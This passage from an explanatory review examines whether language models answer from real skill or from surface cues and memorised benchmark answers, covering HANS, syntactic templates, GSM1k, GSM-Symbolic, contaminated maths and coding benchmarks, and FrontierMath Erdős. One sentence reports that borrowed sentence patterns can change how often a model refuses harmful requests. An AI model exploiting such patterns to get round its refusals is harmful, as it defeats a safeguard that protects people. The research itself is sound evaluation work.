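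| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Word overlap misleads | Run of words misleads | Complete clause misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples in the prompt | 35.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

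The model in the last row probably gave the same answer to nearly everything, since it scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%. Its zeros therefore don't show reliance on any cue. Llama 2 70B did much better on ordinary pairs, so its low scores on the misleading ones are more informative.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Their Llama 2 results fit this only when the prompt contains examples, and GPT-4 did best overall. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the opposite for the Llama 3.1 base models, which improved on HANS as their size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. These models needed examples in the prompt to do well. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues also trained two models and found almost no overlap between the HANS pairs and the training text.

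### Grammatical templates and subject areas

HANS tests cues that connect two sentences. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked at a cue inside a single sentence, its grammatical pattern. A program labels each word with its part of speech, such as adverb or past participle, and counts which sequences of labels recur. They call a frequent sequence a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If a template $\tau$ is much more common in one subject area $d$ than in the data as a whole,

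$$P(\tau\mid d)\gg P(\tau),$$

a model can use the template to guess the subject.

To control this link, Shaib and colleagues took facts from TREx, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and gave each type of fact its own template. They worded the templates so that no word indicated which fact to supply. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 types, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They fine-tuned models from the open OLMo-2 family and tested them on five versions of each sentence. In the examples below, X stands for a place, and the model has to name its country.

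| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonyms | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonyms | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Nonsense words | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and |

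All except the paraphrase keep the template. The next table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first with the template used for each type of fact in training, then with a template from another type.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
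| Nonsense words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another type of fact, and larger models were no less affected. Base models, which had no instruction tuning, showed a similar pattern. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop, because the models had seen those templates in training with other subjects.

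It is less clear that the models ignored meaning. The sentences did not specify which fact to supply, and in the training data the template always determined it. For example, one model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". The test counts this as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but in the training data the correct completion for this template was always the kind of thing the subject is.

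The antonyms are also weaker evidence than they look. "Lack a detachment" means "be attached", so the example in the table hardly reverses the meaning.

In the controlled test, instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer to at most 24% of nonsense sentences in the right template, which counts against the idea that grammar alone triggers the answer. Shaib and colleagues do open with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The synonym and antonym sentences keep many of the original's little words, such as "is", "to" and "a", while the nonsense sentence keeps almost none. The models may have learned this frame of little words rather than the sequence of parts of speech. The largest model must also have had other cues, because it still got 84% of the paraphrases right, and those keep words like "fundamental association" but not the template.

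### Models that nobody retrained

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions. They couldn't tell which templates a model had linked to which items, so they used its answers as a guide. They counted a pairing as familiar if the model answered the item correctly with that template, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then compared the model's scores on altered versions of the two groups. When words were replaced with synonyms in a task on judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% in the familiar group and 48% in the unfamiliar one. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both.

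Sorting the prompts this way can produce a gap even if there is no link between templates and subjects. Suppose a model answers half the prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half, which are awkwardly worded, 30% of the time. If synonyms don't change how awkward a prompt is, the model will score 75% on the synonyms of prompts it got right and 37.5% on the synonyms of prompts it got wrong, a gap as large as OLMo's.

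The number of prompts may also have been tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's four scores in the familiar group (33%, 67%, 83% and 50%) are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. The controlled experiment is much better evidence. Shaib and colleagues also report that borrowed sentence patterns can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

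### When using the cue is sensible

Sentence patterns carry real information, so a good predictor is likely to use them. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) trained models on altered text and found that scrambling word order harmed what they learned about verbs more than replacing words did. The reverse was true for nouns. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a strength when a model predicts text well even though the content words have been swapped at random, because this suggests that the model has learned grammar and not just which words occur together.

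People use form this way too. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), volunteers learned to use an invented verb, "blorked", from the sentences it appeared in. In the first experiment, only 5 of 40 could identify any meaning for it. One participant in the second experiment explained, "The structure does the blorking to the thing with wheels."

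How much weight a model should give the cue depends on how clearly the words favour another answer. A cue that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1. If the words of a question favour a different answer by 99 to 1, and the two sources of evidence are independent, that answer should still win by about 5 to 1. If the words favour no answer, the model should follow the cue. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a garbled question about Paris is asking for its country, but not to follow the template when the words clearly ask about food. Shaib and colleagues' neutral sentences mostly test the first situation, while HANS tests the second, since its sentences have clear meanings that contradict the cue.

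Even if a model gives a sentence pattern the right weight, that weight stays right only while the pattern's link to the correct answer holds. A model that learned its odds from MNLI would be badly calibrated in a legal assistant whose users mostly ask about misleading clauses.

### Separating a cue from odd wording

If a model's accuracy drops when the wording changes, that is weak evidence that it relied on the old wording as a cue. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that unfamiliar forms were harder for every model it tested, and altered versions of benchmark problems can be harder for the same reason.

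The type of mistake is more informative than the drop in accuracy. A model confused by odd wording should make varied errors, while one that relies on a cue should give the wrong answer that the cue points to. "Province" for Catalonia is an error of the second kind. Shaib and colleagues print a random sample of seven errors. Three of these have fluent wording, and in all three the answer fits the type of fact that the template was associated with in training. A count of such errors over the whole test would be more convincing than the drop in accuracy.

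The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on the same facts and sentence templates, but swap which template goes with which type of fact, and then give both copies the same test sentences. If they gave opposite answers, the cause would have to be the link learned in training, because awkward wording would affect both copies.

Where retraining is too expensive, researchers can take misleading test items from natural text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, selected so that reviews mentioning ambiance were always positive and the rest always negative. This link doesn't hold in the 4,279 test reviews. Because these are ordinary reviews, strange wording can't explain a model's failure on them.

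All these designs require someone to suspect the cue beforehand. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates that step by having a language model propose surface patterns in the training data, each with short code to detect it. It then tests the candidates by editing texts and checking whether a classifier's answers change.

### Reasoning before answering

Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, though MIT reports that they plan to. In a related test, Yuan and colleagues told Llama 2 13B to think step by step. Its accuracy on HANS pairs where a run of words was a misleading cue rose from 6.0% to 56.8%, but accuracy on pairs where the same cue was right fell from 99.7% to 52.5%. The model had stopped following the cue without learning what to do instead, and its average over the two halves barely changed.

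*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports more encouraging results for newer models. It tested them on sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. A model can guess the meaning of such sentences from what usually happens instead of working out the grammar. At the sixth level of complexity, a Claude model without reasoning answered 80.9% of easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With reasoning, the scores were about 95% and 92%. On hard questions, plausibility made little difference with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy from under 20% to about 60%. In Gemini and DeepSeek models, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences, so it doesn't always weaken the shortcut.

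Logic puzzles can separate validity from believability, since a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time, and its answers matched the believability of the conclusion 51.7% of the time. A model that judged only validity would get about the same believability score, though the paper describes that score as a struggle with plausibility. Two small Llama models matched believability more often than validity, by 8.5 and 14.5 percentage points.

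## Maths and coding benchmarks whose answers may have been seen

When developers introduce a new language model, they usually report its scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers. People post these questions and their solutions across the web, and later models train on those pages. A high score can then come from solving the problems, remembering the answers, or both.

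### New questions written to match an old test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with 1,319 in the test set. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a similar set, GSM1k, without using language models, and kept it private. A model that has simply learned to solve such problems should do equally well on both sets.

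Comparing scores on new and old questions works only if the two sets are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 that best matched the size of the answers in GSM8k. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In another test, 14 people each solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, but a test with so few people could easily miss a small difference in difficulty.

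Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new questions. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models scored lower at nearly every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both sets. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain the drops, because harder questions should also have lowered the scores of other models with similar ability.

Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Membership inference uses the same signal, but for a single passage rather than averaged over a whole test. The correlation suggests that some models had partly memorised the test, but it leaves much of the difference between models unexplained.

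The small drops among the best models are less reassuring than they look. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share $m$, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then

$$\text{old score}-\text{new score}=\big(a+m(1-a)\big)-a=m(1-a).$$

If half the answers are memorised, a model that can solve 50% of the questions gains 25 points on the old test, and one that can solve 95% gains only 2.5. A strong model may therefore show only a small drop on the new test even if it had seen every old question, because memorisation added little to its score. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the best models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone.

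A model called Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, and solved just over half of the new ones. By the same formula, it would have memorised about one answer in eight, but it had evidently learned some school maths as well.

### When a drop is larger than chance

A drop can also come from luck in which questions people happened to write. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 84% on 200 fresh questions. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

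$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{200}}\approx 2.6\text{ points}.$$

The old score is uncertain too. If it comes from 1,319 questions, its standard error is 0.8 points, which brings the standard error of the drop to 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the drop is 0.7 to 11.3 points. If the old test also had only 200 questions, the interval is −0.6 to 12.6 points, so there may have been no real drop.

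Neither interval accounts for a difference in difficulty between the old and fresh questions. If the fresh questions are 2 points harder for a model that has seen neither set, only 4 points are left to explain, which is within the margin of error even with the larger old test. GSM1k is large enough that Phi-2's drop of 6 points is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

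*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticizes developers for usually leaving out error bars when they report scores on question-and-answer tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual formula tends to give error bars that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Old questions with new numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions each, all requiring the same steps as the originals. Of the 25 models they tried, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered test. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

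Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but they also concluded more broadly that these models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. Part of their evidence was how much each model's score varied across the altered tests. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher.

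Independent random errors would produce a spread at least this large. If a model has a 20% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically differ by about 18 points. The spread is therefore not evidence of anything beyond the error rate. The same is true of the finding that scores varied more on harder questions, because the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, and this grows as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%.

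The drop in scores for 21 of the 25 models is harder to dismiss. If the models' results were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided about once in 2,200 tries. But every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those were slightly easier than the altered versions, most models would score lower on the altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing numbers close to the original ranges. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-tests 20 open models with a method that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and argues that the original conclusion is on "shaky statistical ground". It attributes part of the drop to biases in the dataset, but also identifies specific weaknesses in the models.

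Other altered questions were harder by design. In one, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs \$31. The hardest version adds a price cut to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over \$10. The same call then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = \$24, less 25%, or \$18. Accuracy fell as clauses were added, but people would also make more mistakes on the longer problem, so this is weak evidence that the models had been recalling answers.

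The largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant clause to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also did significantly worse, with drops too large to be explained by chance.

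Contamination doesn't explain the mistake well either, because a model couldn't have remembered 185 as an answer from GSM8k. A better explanation is a habit of using every number in the question, which works in ordinary school problems because nearly every number is needed. This habit is a spurious regularity much like the sentence patterns in the previous section, and it predicts exactly this mistake. Most models kept the habit even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the useless clause. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

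### Finishing a question from its first part

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised questions by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they wrote the rest word for word. The tests included MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems, and problems from the AMC and AIME, two American maths competitions. The newest tests were AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

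| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results on the newer tests and from the Llama model give a baseline for how often a model can guess the endings without having memorised them. If the endings were easy to guess, Qwen should have guessed some of them on LiveMathBench, and Llama should have guessed more of them on MATH-500. It is hard to see how Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish more than half the MATH-500 problems exactly without having seen them. MinervaMath is an older public test, yet the models completed almost none of its problems, so a question's presence on the web doesn't mean that a model has memorised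 it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues found coherent working in many of the answers, sometimes with valid Python code that nobody had run. They take this as a sign that the training data contained worked solutions. But the model could also have remembered the rest of each question and then solved it, which would explain both the score and the working.

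### Gains from random rewards

This contamination affects how to interpret a surprising result about reinforcement learning. In the usual method for maths, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several groups found that Qwen2.5 models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Llama models improved little or not at all.

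Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and found that much of the improvement came from formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never trained on conversations, and putting the questions in a chat format lowered its score sharply. Training with rewards, even random ones, mostly restored the score it got without the chat format.

To see what happens on problems that no model could have memorised, they generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers. An exact match was nearly impossible because many answers had long decimals, so the reward depended on how close an answer $a$ was to the true value $b$:

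$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on the shorter problems that mostly disappeared on the longer ones. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

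They also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. The training algorithm limits how far one update can move a token's probability, in this case to about 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Random rewards have no average effect inside the band, but they push the probability back up if it falls below the band and down if it rises above. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens, including those of a memorised answer, even more likely.

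But the same mechanism would also strengthen an answer that the model finds likely because it can solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' experiment does not rule out Qwen's greater skill at maths as the cause, though they claim it does. Their new problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, unlike the word problems in MATH-500, and they used a different kind of reward. To rule out skill, they would need to show that random rewards fail to improve results on new competition problems like those in MATH-500. Even so, a gain on MATH-500 in a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning, and researchers who report one should repeat the experiment on unseen questions and in other model families.

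### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers who have the training data can look for the documents that made an answer likely. The direct way would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on a training document $z$ and $f(\theta)$ for the log-probability of the answer. Giving the document slightly more weight in training would change $f$ at the rate

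$$\text{influence}(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla f$ makes the answer more likely, and training on the document moves them along $-\nabla L$. The influence is large when the two directions are similar. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

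Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and to 2.5 billion tokens of their training data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from question to question. For three simple kinds of maths problem, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to matter for different problems of the same kind, and many demonstrated a method with formulas or code.

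This is what we would expect if the models had learned a procedure from worked examples. The 2.5 billion tokens are only part of the training data, so an answer could have been elsewhere in it, but the same was true of the factual answers, and those did turn up. The approximation is a more serious limit, and so is the simplicity of the problems, since a model could work out a sum by a general method and still recall the answer to a famous competition question.

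### Faulty tests and remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

In coding benchmarks, the marking can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug, and the model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected these tasks in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

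One reason is that faulty tests reject good fixes. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the task never specified, such as a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention. The engineers reviewed only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks they found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

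The other reason is that models may have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to see whether they could reproduce details of the tasks or the original fixes. Each could do so for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that skips a database query when the username is missing. A good programmer could have guessed most of this fix from the hint in the prompt, but GPT-5.2 also included the original's check for a missing password. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which is stronger evidence of exposure. OpenAI gives no overall rate, so the examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how much this raised their scores.

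The faulty tests help reveal exposure because a model can hardly pass a test that requires an unstated detail unless the detail was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. Django's release notes contain this fact, so it may reflect ordinary knowledge of the project rather than memory of the benchmark, but neither is skill at fixing bugs. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, though exposure may not explain all of them.

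OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder cases of exposure. The leading models' scores on the public part have also risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's tasks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were unsolved in August 2026, so there were no answers for a model to copy. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of \$300 and 72 hours, and has no internet access.

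OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the two was a conjecture about infinite graphs, which Astra disproved for \$218. The other, which it proved for \$247, was about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the result didn't count towards the score because the attempt cost \$405, which was over the limit. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the property that no two groups of them have the same sum. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, with a smaller largest number. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra showed that it need not be. The attempt went over the limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom had calculated its costs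 at the rates of a model half as expensive. They corrected the costs afterwards, but Astra had already worked to a larger budget than the other models.

Two successes in 68 are too few to rank the models. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of −1% to 7% for the success rate, but a rate can't be negative, and the formula shouldn't be used for such small numbers. An exact method gives about 0.4% to 10%. If two equally good models had two successes between them, one of them would have both about half the time.

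In further attempts with varying budgets and set-ups, Astra solved the graph problem all six times and the problem about primes all four times, and it solved three other conjectures at least once. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments for each of the first two problems. This also counts against recitation, since a model repeating a stored proof would probably produce the same one each time. The computing for these results cost more than \$220,000 in total.

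The scores may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized.

By 29 October 2026, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a batch of more than 700 papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model 4,000 problems and claims solutions to at least 372. Only 127 of these came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. The solutions can now enter the training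 data of later models. Epoch AI can leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, but this makes the test smaller, and the remaining conjectures are probably the hardest.

A model that produces a verified solution to an open problem can't have copied the whole answer, but it may have copied most of the method. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to known techniques, and that experts can take a long time to judge how new an idea is. The four scores of zero don't show that the other models only recall answers, since most professional mathematicians would also fail to solve any of these problems in three days.

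Success on open problems also doesn't show how much of a model's score on an ordinary benchmark comes from memory. The arithmetic networks trained on wrong answers could both apply a rule and recall exceptions, and a model that proves new theorems may still have memorised MATH-500. Memorised answers would hardly change such a strong model's score on school maths, because it could solve nearly all the problems anyway. They could raise its score on SWE-bench Verified a great deal, because a hidden test can require a function called `get_annotation`, and a model can't work out that name through skill alone.
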